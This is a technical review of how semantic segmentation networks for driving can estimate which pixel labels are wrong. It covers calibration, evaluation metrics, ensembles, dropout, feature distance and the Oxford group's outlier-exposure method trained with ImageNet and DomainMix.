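# Learning pixel-level uncertainty from uncurated driving footage

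## How a driving system labels a street scene, and why it can be confidently wrong

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, car or person. Self-driving cars and other outdoor robots use it to find the drivable surface, to pick out objects that may move, and to decide which parts of a scene are permanent enough to navigate by. Neural networks do this well on streets that resemble their training images, but on other streets they make more mistakes, many of them with high confidence. Since 2021 a group at the Oxford Robotics Institute has been developing networks that learn to identify which of their pixel labels are likely to be wrong. Its later methods learn this from ordinary, unlabelled driving video.

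*Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example of the problem, a street image with a horse on the road. Horse is not one of the 19 classes on the list.

### From pixels to a class and a confidence

The photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns this grid into a coarser one in which each position holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what that patch of the image and its surroundings look like. The second half, the decoder, expands the grid back to full size and gives each pixel a score for each of the 19 classes. The class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label.

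A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If s₁ to s₁₉ are the scores of one pixel, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₉))

The 19 results add up to 1, and the largest of them is the usual measure of the network's confidence.

As an invented example, a pixel on the horse's flank might score 6 for car, 3 for person, 2 for terrain and far less for every other class. Softmax divides 100% among these classes, with no option for "none of these", and gives car about 94%. Subtracting 10 from every score leaves car at 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So if all the scores drop by the same amount because the pixel resembles none of the classes, the confidence doesn't change.

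The network trains on images that people have labelled pixel by pixel. The loss for each pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss. The loss reaches zero only at p = 1, which would require an infinite gap between the correct class's score and the others, so widening that gap always lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes the network towards extreme confidence on its training images, which are the only images the loss covers.

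### What the confidence is worth on an unfamiliar street

A network is well calibrated if about 80% of the pixels it labels with 80% confidence are labelled correctly, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation* (Williams, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the Oxford group, reviews experiments on calibration, most of them with networks that classify whole images. In these experiments, modern networks were overconfident even on new images of the same kind as their training images, and calibration got worse as the images became less familiar. Engineers can divide all the scores by a constant, the softmax temperature, chosen so that average confidence matches average accuracy on familiar data, but this correction does not carry over to unfamiliar data.

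Williams concludes that the confidence scores rank pixels wrongly, and are not just on the wrong scale. The ranking error is more damaging because it is harder to correct. An engineer could adjust scores that were always 20 points too high, but if mislabeled pixels score at least as high as correctly labeled ones, no threshold will separate them.

The same review also includes a contrary result, that large image classifiers keep their calibration better on unfamiliar data than small ones do. But all the classifiers in that experiment had first been trained on large, varied image collections, and Williams takes the finding to apply mainly to large-scale image recognition, not to large networks trained on a narrow set of street scenes.

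There is also a mathematical reason why a network can be confidently wrong. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into regions and each score is a linear function of the input within a region. The outermost regions extend without limit, so the gap between the top score and the others usually keeps growing as an input moves outwards, and softmax turns a large gap into near-certainty. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always give high confidence far from the training data, so confidence can't be relied on to fall with distance. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum,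 which limits how far any photograph can be from the training data, so the result does not prove that any particular horse will get a confident label.

### When the street changes

Researchers call the setting of the labelled training images the source domain. A target domain is a different setting where the network has to work but for which no labelled training images exist. The difference between data from the two domains is a distribution shift. Some of the resulting errors come from classes missing from the list, such as the horse, and others from listed classes that look unfamiliar, such as a gravel road.

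In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested a network trained on central European streets with images from the United States. It labeled the sky and traffic signs poorly, though both are ordinary parts of a street scene.

They also measured the effect of daylight on an object detector, which draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. After training on 30,000 daytime images, it scored 30.6 (in average precision, out of 100) by day and 23.6 at other times. Training at the wrong time of day accounts for less than 2 points of this 7-point drop. The rest arises because dark scenes are harder even for a detector trained on them, as one trained on 30,000 of the darker images scored just 25.3 on images of that kind. That detector scored 25.9 by day, nearly 5 points below the one trained on daytime images.

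A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which it is designed to drive safely. To use a trained network within an ODD, developers collect training images from those conditions and then test the vehicle in them. But Williams points out that conditions can change during a drive. The weather may change, the sun may come out, someone may alter the street furniture, or an animal may walk into the road. Such changes can take the vehicle outside its ODD, and the softmax confidence does not reliably show when this has happened.

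Four public datasets recur in the research on this problem, and all four can share the same 19 classes.

For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded street scenes in 50 cities, mostly German, from spring to autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled images and is the usual source domain.

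Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD), a dataset by Yu and colleagues, contains 100,000 videos that drivers uploaded from across the United States. About half were recorded by day and half by night. The dataset also includes pixel labels for 10,000 images.

The KITTI segmentation benchmark is small, with 200 labelled training images and 200 test images, all from in and around Karlsruhe in Germany.

WildDash is the hardest of the four. For its second version, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues searched public dashcam videos from more than 150 countries and picked out frames by hand that showed fog, glare, dirty windscreens and other hazards (*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, 2022). This version has 5,032 scenes, 4,256 of which are public.

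### Why more labels do not settle it

Williams objects that labelling images from more places, the obvious remedy, takes too long. Annotation and quality control took 1.5 hours per Cityscapes image, or 7,500 hours for all 5,000, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person. These figures are minimums, because Cordts and colleagues reported "more than 1.5 h on average" in the original paper. They also had annotators make 20,000 rough labels, in under 7 minutes each, by drawing loose polygons that stay inside an object and ignore its exact edge.

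*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) still gives 1.5 hours as the time needed for full segmentation with careful, hand-drawn outlines, compared with 7 seconds for a single bounding box. But annotators have not had to draw every outline by hand since Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2023. When a user clicks on an object, SAM returns its outline but not the name of its class.

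Das, Kukleva and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?*, combined SAM with scribbles, short strokes that an annotator draws across each class in an estimated 2.2 minutes per image. Their method separates the objects within a class, places clicks along the centre line of each object, and keeps whichever of SAM's three candidate outlines best fits the scribble. They scored the results by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the true label by the number covered by either, then averages this ratio over all classes. A network trained on the scribbles reached 71.5, against 76.0 with full labels. Labelling time for the 2,975 training images fell from 4,463 hours to 109, or about 2.4% of the time for full labels (the paper gives 2% in one place and 6% in another).

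The clever part is necessary. When the same team fed the scribbles to SAM and trained directly on its output, the score was 24.2, far below the 62.6 from training on the scribbles alone.

Video can also reduce the amount of hand labelling needed. Each finely labelled Cityscapes image is one frame of a 30-frame clip. In *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?*, Some and Namboodiri (2025) used SAM 2, SAM's successor, to carry the hand-made labels to other frames of the same clip, while keeping the training set the same size. When a third of the images were labelled by hand and the rest by SAM 2, the network scored 74.48 mIoU, compared with 75.65 when all were labelled by hand. When only 9% were labelled by hand and the training set had many near-identical frames from each remaining clip, the score fell to 63.70.

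Poor automatic labels do not seem to be the cause, because a network trained only on SAM 2's labels, with two frames from each clip, still reached 74.84. The worst training set lacked variety. SAM 2 can only follow objects that appear in the hand-labelled frame, so it leaves anything that enters the scene later unlabelled.

Labelling has become faster in other ways too. In *SAM 3* (2025), Meta's researchers doubled their annotation output on an unfamiliar kind of image by having AI models check the proposed outlines, while people still corrected the hard cases. In *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026), models that handle both images and text made it faster to label vehicles in 3D. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), general-purpose models produce a first draft of the pixel labels that is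 usually good for the common classes, and people fill in the rare classes and fix the remaining errors.

The argument from cost is therefore much weaker than it looked in the 2024 thesis, but the argument from coverage has hardly changed. A labelled training set can only remove distribution shift if it approximates every scene the vehicle may meet, and cheaper labels don't help with scenes that no camera has recorded. They also help least with rare things, which a network is most likely to get wrong. Zendel and colleagues, who searched worldwide for unusual scenes, assume that no specification of the task can cover every variation.

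### Reducing errors and detecting them

One way to reduce errors is to label more images. Another is domain adaptation, in which the network trains on labelled source images together with target images that have few or no labels, to make fewer mistakes in the target domain. A third is to start with a model trained on a very wide variety of natural images. All three widen the range of conditions in which the network works.

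Detection marks a mislabeled pixel as unreliable but doesn't correct its label. If the marked pixels lie across the planned path, the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

Williams expects detecting an unfamiliar scene to be easier than labelling it correctly, because labelling requires a network to tell all the new things in the scene apart, while detection only requires it to separate the known classes from everything else. This is plausible for a horse but less obviously true of a gravel track, where somebody must first decide whether gravel counts as road. Detection also has a practical argument in its favour. A car has limited memory and little time per image, which favours small specialised networks, and there will always be scenes that a small network cannot label reliably.

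Neither approach replaces the other. Domain adaptation may teach a network that gravel can be road, and each pixel it then labels correctly no longer needs a flag. This matters a lot, because a vehicle that treats half of every image as unreliable will spend most of its time stopped. But adaptation with a fixed list of 19 classes can never produce the right label for the horse, so the best available outcome is a wrong label with a warning attached.

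## What it means for a pixel to be uncertain

Uncertainty about a pixel's label is aleatoric when the image contains too little information to determine the label, and epistemic when the uncertainty comes from flaws in the network or its training.

Williams classifies uncertainty by whether a designer could remove it. A better choice of architecture, training data or optimiser could in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero, but no such choice would help with uncertainty caused by fog, darkness, sensor noise, a smudged lens or a signpost so distant that it covers three pixels. The distinction is useful when deciding which images to label next, because the network can learn from a clear picture of something new but not from a black frame.

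Distributional uncertainty is the uncertainty behind errors caused by distribution shift, which can involve classes outside the label set or unfamiliar-looking examples of classes within it. It is harder to say whether this uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, and the Oxford group has given more than one answer.

### Where distribution shift fits

Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2021) noted in *Fool Me Once* that researchers often treat distributional uncertainty as a kind of epistemic uncertainty, but they called it "largely irreducible", like aleatoric uncertainty. They set epistemic uncertainty aside on the grounds that better training and more data can reduce it.

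In 2024 Williams and colleagues divided distributional uncertainty into two kinds. They argued that unknown classes cause aleatoric uncertainty, since a network with a fixed list of classes can never label them correctly, and that unfamiliar appearance relates to epistemic uncertainty, since more varied labels would reduce it. In a thesis from the same year, Williams wrote that all distributional uncertainty is epistemic in theory, but that in practice its type depends on the designer's decisions.

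The theoretical part of that claim rests on the idea that the number of nameable things is finite, so a large enough network with enough labelled images could learn them all. Williams gives an idea of the price. A network with 400,000 parameters sorts images into 10 classes with 92.74% accuracy, while reaching 90.05% on 1,000 classes took 893 million parameters. (The 10-class images are also tiny, so the number of classes is not the only difference.)

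The designer's decisions can determine whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. For a network with only the 19 listed outputs, the uncertainty about the horse on the road is aleatoric. But a designer could add a twentieth output for "none of these" and train it on the pixels that annotators left outside the list, which Cityscapes calls void. More examples would then reduce the error, so the uncertainty about the horse in the same photograph would become epistemic.

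*Fool Me Once* includes a case that is easier to classify. A pedestrian stands closer to the camera than any in the training images, and an ordinary segmentation network confidently labels the pedestrian's shirt as sky. The photograph is clear and "person" is one of the network's classes, so labelling more close-up people should fix the error.

Heather is a harder case because it may or may not belong to an existing class. In Cityscapes the terrain class means patches of grass, and the nearest equivalent in the Oxford group's images of the Scottish Highlands is heather moorland. More pictures of heather will help if the annotators count it as terrain. Otherwise, heather has no right label, like the horse. Williams makes the same point about unpaved ground beside a road in the New Forest, in southern England, where the pixels don't determine whether the ground counts as road.

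The thesis therefore seems right that the category depends on how the task is set up. The category matters mainly for the choice of method. Epistemic methods typically vary the network and run it several times, while many aleatoric methods estimate uncertainty from the image in a single run, which suits a car with limited computing power. Calling distributional uncertainty partly aleatoric gives a reason to consider the methods that need less computation. That is convenient for the Oxford group, but Williams relies little on the label and says that the choice should depend on practicality and measured performance.

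The last hard case is a new car model with an odd shape that the network still labels as a car. The pixels are unfamiliar, but the label is correct. Whether a good uncertainty estimate should flag them depends on whether the test measures detection of unfamiliar objects or of labeling errors.

### Calibration, unfamiliarity and error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the pixels into bins by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pixels:

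ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, trained a network on Cityscapes and measured an ECE of 1.49 percentage points on new Cityscapes images and 9.55 on BDD. Averaging the outputs of five networks trained on images with altered colours or styles reduced the BDD figure to 1.09. The averaging accounts for only part of this improvement, because the five networks individually already averaged 4.56.

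An uncertainty estimate can also be useless despite a low ECE. A network that labels 70% of pixels correctly and reports 70% confidence for every pixel is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish correctly labeled pixels from mislabeled ones.

In out-of-distribution (OoD) detection, the uncertainty estimate should flag pixels that lie outside the distribution of the labelled training data, such as those of the new car model. In misclassification detection, it should flag pixels that the network labels wrongly, so it should not flag the car, which the network labels correctly. If the network mislabels a kerb in poor light, the estimate should flag it in misclassification detection but not in OoD detection, because the kerb looks much like those in training.

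Williams argues that misclassification detection is the right test for a robot, because each new image changes the robot's picture of its surroundings and may immediately change what it does. An average over thousands of pixels is little help in judging the particular pixels in front of the vehicle. The danger comes from wrong labels rather than from unfamiliar objects as such, and a vehicle that treated every new car model as uncertain would brake for ordinary traffic.

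However, misclassification detection gives a network no credit for being uncertain about an odd-looking car that it labels correctly in one frame, even though it may mislabel the car in the next. Each network is also tested on a different problem, because each makes its own errors. This makes comparisons harder, as the scores below show.

### Scoring the warnings

To score misclassification detection, an evaluator picks a threshold, calls every pixel on one side of it certain and the rest uncertain, and checks the labels against the correct ones. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pixels:

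| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong | 50 | 250 |

Precision is the share of pixels classed as certain that are accurate, which is 600/650, or 0.923. Recall is the share of accurate pixels that are classed as certain, which is 600/700, or 0.857.

Williams and colleagues value precision more, because confident errors cause accidents while needless doubt mostly makes a robot slow. They therefore use the F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall but favours precision. If TP is the number of accurate and certain pixels, FP wrong and certain, and FN accurate and uncertain, then

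F0.5 = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + FP + 0.25 FN)

A wrong pixel marked certain adds four times as much to the denominator of F0.5 as an accurate pixel marked uncertain. In the example, F0.5 is 750/(750 + 50 + 25), or 0.909.

Detection accuracy is the share of all pixels that are either accurate and certain or wrong and uncertain, here 850/1,000, or 0.85. Both kinds of mistake count equally. Williams and colleagues consider it suitable when later processing can filter out errors. For example, a robot building a map sees the same place from several angles and can take a majority vote.

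p(a,c) is the share of all pixels that are both accurate and certain, here 0.60. It measures how much usable labelling is left after excluding the pixels marked uncertain.

These figures all depend on the threshold, but two other scores, AUROC and AUPR, summarise every threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of accurate pixels marked certain (0.857 in the example) against the share of wrong pixels marked certain (50/300, or 0.167). AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen accurate pixel gets a higher certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Guessing gives an AUPR of roughly the share of pixels that are accurate, 0.70 here.

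Only the ROC curve is independent of how many pixels the network labels correctly, although the thesis and the 2024 paper both describe the two curves this way. If the number of wrong pixels in the example doubles, to 100 certain and 500 uncertain, both quantities on the ROC curve stay the same, but precision drops from 0.923 to 0.857. So a difference in AUPR between two networks, or between two towns, may partly reflect a difference in labelling accuracy.

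### How to score well by rejecting everything

A network that mislabels most of a scene can get a high detection accuracy by marking every pixel uncertain. This happened in the Oxford experiments, where detection accuracy is reported at the best threshold. On the Scottish images, a deterministic uncertainty method (explained below) reached 0.649 with a p(a,c) of 0.000, which means it rejected practically every pixel and returned no usable labels. An ensemble of five networks had a p(a,c) of 0.175, but it would rank lower on detection accuracy alone, at 0.634.

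In London the same deterministic method's score and p(a,c) were both 0.625, because this time the best threshold accepted everything. The method therefore caught no errors, and its score was the accuracy of the labels. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 in both places.

A deliberately weakened version of the Oxford group's network scored even higher in Scotland, with a detection accuracy of 0.902. Its training had collapsed, so it represented nearly everything as road. It was wrong about roughly nine pixels in ten and rejected almost all of them. Williams and colleagues struck the result out of their table because its p(a,c) was 0.000.

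F0.5 is less prone to this problem because it falls to zero when no accurate pixel is certain. But a network that labels only 50 of 1,000 pixels correctly, and is certain of exactly those 50, still scores 1 on precision, recall, F0.5, detection accuracy, AUROC and AUPR. Only its p(a,c) of 0.05 shows that a vehicle could do almost nothing with its output. However, p(a,c) weights all pixels equally, so a pixel on a child counts as much as one on the sky.

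### Estimating uncertainty without outside data

The standard estimators use only the labelled training images. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the confidence described earlier, which the network already computes.

Softmax confidence ignores the overall level of the class scores, a defect that the closely related energy score corrects. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores, log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₉)). For the invented horse pixel, with scores of 6 for car, 3 for person and 2 for terrain, it is about 6.07. Subtracting 10 from every score lowers it to −3.93 but leaves the softmax confidence at 94%. A pixel that resembles none of the classes can therefore stand out by its low energy score.

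#### Running the network several times

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network several times, producing slightly different probabilities each time. Many settings of the network's parameters would fit the training images about equally well, and in the Bayesian interpretation, the random passes approximate a sample of those settings.

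The estimator averages the passes to get a probability p̄ₖ for each class k, and then computes the predictive entropy, a measure of how spread out these averages are:

PE = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

PE alone cannot show why the average probabilities are spread across classes. With two possible classes, a pixel averages 50% for each if half the passes give 100% to one class and half give 100% to the other, but also if every pass gives 50% to each. PE is 0.69 in both cases (using natural logarithms). Mutual information separates them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes from PE. It is 0.69 in the first case, where the passes disagree, which points to epistemic uncertainty, and zero in the second, where every pass gives the same even split.

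Dropout requires choosing a dropout rate and a number of passes. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that higher dropout rates improve calibration but make the labels worse. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which deals with medical images, the benefit of extra passes tailed off after 20 to 30. Dropout also tended to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of picking out the errors, which would be a problem for driving.

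A deep ensemble replaces the random passes with several separately trained networks. Each starts from different random parameters and trains on the images in a different order, and the estimator averages their outputs in the same way. The predicted labels often improve as well. But Cygert and colleagues found that segmentation networks performed poorly when trained from random parameters, so they started from networks trained on ImageNet and made them differ by using different architectures and image alterations.

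The cost is plain from the speeds that Williams and colleagues measured, in images per second, with a fairly small network:

| Method | Data-centre graphics processor | Laptop processor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, one pass | 159.1 | 1.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 8 passes | 19.6 | 0.46 |
| Ensemble of 5, all held in memory | 27.2 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble of 5, loaded one at a time | 5.3 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble of 10, all held in memory | 16.6 | 0.38 |

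Twenty images a second may not be enough, because a car has weaker hardware than a data centre and needs it for other work too. Williams gives the example of a small robotics computer with 4 GB of graphics memory, which cannot hold five accurate segmentation networks at once. One solution is distillation, which trains a single network to reproduce the uncertainty estimates of the dropout passes or the ensemble. This network needs only one pass but loses some quality.

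#### Measuring distance between features

Feature-distance methods look at the feature vector inside the network instead of its final scores. After training, they record the average feature vector μ of each class and the way the vectors spread around it, summarised in a covariance matrix Σ. For a new pixel with feature vector z, they compute the Mahalanobis distance to each class:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

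A pixel is uncertain if its features are far from every class. A step of a given size adds more to this distance in a direction where the training features hardly vary. Computing the uncertainty takes one pass through the network and a small calculation.

Features and class scores are useful for detecting different kinds of unknowns. Williams describes an experiment on whole images in which class scores were better at detecting plants from unlisted species, because the classifier gave similar scores to several of the plants it had learned. Features did better when the unknowns were pictures of textures with no recognisable object. A method that combined the two got some of the benefit of both.

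Deterministic uncertainty methods try to make feature distance more meaningful by changing how the network trains. They use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the whole network f, there is then a constant M such that

distance(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ M × distance(x₁, x₂)

These methods are meant to make distance between features reflect difference in meaning, so that a horse lands far from the cars. The inequality can't guarantee this, because it only stops similar inputs from ending up far apart, and different inputs can still end up together. After training, the methods fit a statistical model to the features, such as a bell-shaped distribution for each class, and treat pixels whose features fall in sparse regions as uncertain. Each run after that takes one pass.

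### How the estimators stand in 2026

These methods are still the standard that new estimators try to beat. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares a new estimator with Monte Carlo dropout, a five-network ensemble and a deterministic method, among others. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) calls deep ensembles a gold standard.

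That reputation needs some qualification. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) reports that on MUAD, a driving dataset made for studying uncertainty, ensembles of four networks did best on most measures but were worse calibrated than a single plain network. This can happen partly because the top probability of an average can never exceed the average of the top probabilities, so an ensemble is at most as confident as its members are on average. Any drop in confidence helps when the members are overconfident, as on an unfamiliar street, but can hurt when they are not. Cygert and colleagues also found worse calibration in an ensemble of five, which had an ECE of 1.02 while its members averaged 0.21 on video game images that resembled the training images.

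Methods that need less computation than an ensemble can also be better at finding unknown objects. *Energy-Aware NECO* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) combines the energy score with a measure of how closely a pixel's features follow the main directions of variation in familiar images. On a small version of MUAD, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.854 in one pass, compared with 0.812 for an ensemble and 0.817 for the energy score alone.

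But the ensemble was better when the threshold was set to catch nearly every unknown pixel, as a cautious engineer might want. The dataset is also small and includes little extreme light or weather. The test was of OoD detection, whereas in the Oxford group's tests of misclassification detection, methods that need several passes did better on average than single-pass ones.

*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests one segmentation design, Mask2Former, on two driving datasets (Cityscapes and the simulated VIPER), with three encoders and 39 ways of producing predictions. These include Monte Carlo dropout, using earlier video frames aligned with the current one, and test-time augmentation, which flips or rescales the image and checks whether the labels change. The baseline each had to beat was the best result from a single ordinary pass of the same network.

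No combination of dataset and encoder gave a dependable improvement. Test-time augmentation was simple and often effective, while mixing several methods helped mainly with calibration. Earlier frames looked excellent for detecting unknown objects, but Smith and Ferrie point out that their set-up made this easy, because the objects were added to the test images and not to the earlier frames. A real object, such as a horse, would usually have appeared in the earlier frames too.

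When Smith and Ferrie trained on one dataset and tested on the other, using several passes still often beat using one by more than 10% at detecting unknown objects, but absolute performance collapsed. An estimator can therefore beat the baseline on an unfamiliar street and still be too poor to rely on. Smith and Ferrie advise starting with the single-pass baseline where mistakes are not critical, and conclude that the general problem is "far from solved".

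Their study includes no ensembles of separately trained networks, so it cannot show whether they are worth the extra computation. It also scores failure detection and OoD detection by image, after combining the pixel estimates, so a method could score well by giving a bad image a high total uncertainty while marking the wrong parts of it. For driving, it matters whether the uncertain patch is in the sky or in the vehicle's lane. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) notes that comprehensive benchmarks of uncertainty in segmentation are still relatively rare.

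More passes also can't supply information missing from training. Five networks trained on the same German streets may all mistake a horse for a car, and their agreement will then look like certainty. Williams identifies a related weakness in feature distance. A network trained to separate 19 classes learns the features that distinguish those classes from each other, which may not include the features that distinguish a horse from them.

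## Using recognition datasets as examples of the unknown

One way to supply the missing information is to train the network on pictures of horses and as many other unlisted things as possible, and penalise it for labelling them confidently. This is called outlier exposure, a name that dates from 2018, when researchers trained anomaly detectors for images and text on an extra collection of outliers. The detectors also got better at spotting kinds of outlier that were not in the collection. The method depends on this result, because nobody can collect pictures of everything that might turn up on a road.

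### Training for low confidence

The loss has one part for known pixels and one for unknown pixels. On labelled street scenes it is the usual −log p of the correct class. The unknown images have no correct class, so there the loss is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly. With K classes and a weight λ between 0 and 1, the total is

L = (1 − λ) × average over known pixels of (−log p_correct) + λ × average over unknown pixels of (−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ)

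The unknown part of the loss can't fall below log K, which it reaches when each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K (about 5.3% for 19 classes). Many papers write this part as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution, which differs only by the constant log K and so trains the network in the same way.

The invented horse pixel from earlier has scores of 6 for car, 3 for person and 2 for terrain. If these are the only classes, the unknown part of the loss is 2.40, compared with a minimum of 1.10. Training lowers this part of the loss by bringing the scores closer together. If this training generalizes to new objects, the horse appears as a patch of low confidence in a single ordinary forward pass.

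In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) applied this loss to street scenes. Their unknowns came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. They removed every image containing a person, a car or any other Cityscapes object, which left 46,751. They then took a network already trained on Cityscapes and retrained it for four rounds, each with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and 297 random images from COCO. A small additional model discarded flagged regions that were likely false alarms. Together, the retraining and filtering cut detection errors by 52% compared with the best baseline, with only a marginal loss in segmentation accuracy.

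Four rounds of 297 images total only 1,188, so a small amount of outlier data can have a large effect. The kind of data also matters. Earlier researchers used the void pixels of Cityscapes as unknowns, but Chan and colleagues found that this failed to generalise to other datasets because the void pixels were too uniform.

### Why ImageNet looked suitable

ImageNet is a large dataset of everyday images built to train and test object recognition, with 1,000 classes of roughly 1,000 images each. Williams treats detecting unknown objects as a simplified form of recognition, since the detector doesn't have to tell the objects apart, and expects images varied enough for recognition to be varied enough for detection too.

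Ideally, the unknown images would cover everything in the world outside the known classes, with every pixel marked as known or unknown. No such dataset exists, so researchers must choose between small datasets with pixel labels, such as COCO, and much larger ones without them. In *Fool Me Once*, Williams and colleagues chose a larger one, ImageNet, and ignored even its image-level labels.

If every ImageNet pixel is labelled unknown, many of the labels will be wrong. A photograph of a hummingbird may be mostly leaves, which belong to the Cityscapes vegetation class, and some ImageNet photographs show cars and buildings, which are also Cityscapes classes.

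In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) had already shown that a network can tolerate this noise. They shrank ImageNet images to 5% of the size of a street scene and pasted them in at random. They trained a separate output of the network to find the pasted pixels, so that noisy examples would not disturb the output that assigns classes.

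They tested the network on whole images from a different collection of scenes, and on animals cut out of the Pascal VOC recognition dataset and pasted into WildDash images. Average precision (AP), the area under the precision–recall curve, measured how well the unknown pixels were detected. The network scored 99.25 out of 100 on the whole images and 46.83 on the pasted animals. Without ImageNet, softmax confidence scored 55.65 and 6.01. Unknown pixels made up about half of the whole-image test and far less of the animal test, so the two AP scores aren't directly comparable. Still, detection was nearly perfect on whole images, while unknown objects inside street scenes remained hard to find. Segmentation accuracy on WildDash fell from 49.07 to 47.37 mIoU.

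### How "Fool Me Once" makes the task harder

If the network receives street scenes and ImageNet photographs as separate images, it can tell them apart by overall appearance, which is of little use for finding one strange object in an otherwise normal street. Pasting an ImageNet crop into a street scene helps only a little, because the crop has a sharp edge and different colours. The network can learn to detect the edge and treat the regions on either side as separate images.

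Williams and colleagues removed these clues with a procedure they called DomainMix:

- They pasted ImageNet crops into street scenes and street crops into ImageNet photographs. They also pasted crops into other images from the same dataset, so a visible crop does not reveal where its content came from.
- They blended the edge of each crop into its surroundings with a Gaussian blur.
- They shifted the crop's average hue and brightness to match the pixels it replaced.
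- They randomly varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each whole image, to bring the colours of the two datasets closer together.

The training loss is contrastive, which means that it compares feature vectors with each other instead of comparing an output with a label. A small extra network, used only in training, reduces the encoder's 512-number vector at each position to 64 numbers. Write z for this shorter vector, scaled to length 1, so that the product zₐ·z_b measures how similar two positions are. For a known position a and another known position b, the loss is

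ℓ(a, b) = −log [ exp(zₐ·z_b / τ) / Σ_c m_c exp(zₐ·z_c / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the other positions in the batch, known and unknown. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and m_c is 1 except for the masked positions described below. The loss falls when known positions become more similar to each other and less similar to unknown ones.

The loss never pulls the features of unknown positions together. A zebra and a teapot have little in common beyond being outside the known classes, so forcing their features to match would be difficult and pointless. The loss is therefore a one-class loss, with all the known classes merged into one.

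Merging the classes need not stop the network from telling road from pavement, because it trains on the ordinary segmentation loss at the same time, and the contrastive loss acts only on the shortened vectors. Williams and colleagues also cite evidence that pulling classes together somewhat makes a network learn structure that isn't specific to any class, which helps it recognise outliers.

To deal with the noise in ImageNet, the mask finds each supposed unknown's greatest similarity to any known position in the batch and ignores the 20% with the highest values. Without it, wrongly marked pixels could dominate the training, because a stretch of real road in an ImageNet photograph would be very similar to known road. For example, if τ is 0.1 and a road position has a similarity of 0.9 with another road position, one unknown position with a similarity of 0.2 to the first gives a loss of about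 0.001. If the unknown's similarity is 0.95 instead, the loss is 0.97.

This also discards useful examples. The mask relies only on similarity, so it can't distinguish an ordinary car in ImageNet from something that merely resembles one, such as a horse-drawn carriage. Examples like the carriage would teach the network the limits of the "car" class.

After this stage, a second decoder learns to mark each pixel as known or unknown while the rest of the network stays fixed. It shares the encoder with the segmentation decoder, so it adds very little computation at inference.

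### Good on pasted objects, less good on real streets

Williams and colleagues first tested the networks on street images into which they had pasted COCO content. They measured the IoU between the pixels flagged as unknown and the pasted ones, at each network's best threshold. The baseline, a network trained only on street data with softmax confidence as its certainty, scored 0.16. The other networks all trained with ImageNet:

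| Loss on unknown pixels | Plain pasting | DomainMix |
|---|---|---|
| Known-or-unknown classification | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Flat output, as in outlier exposure | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Every scheme beat the baseline, and the full method scored more than three times as high. But this test resembles the training task, and the baseline had never trained on a pasted image.

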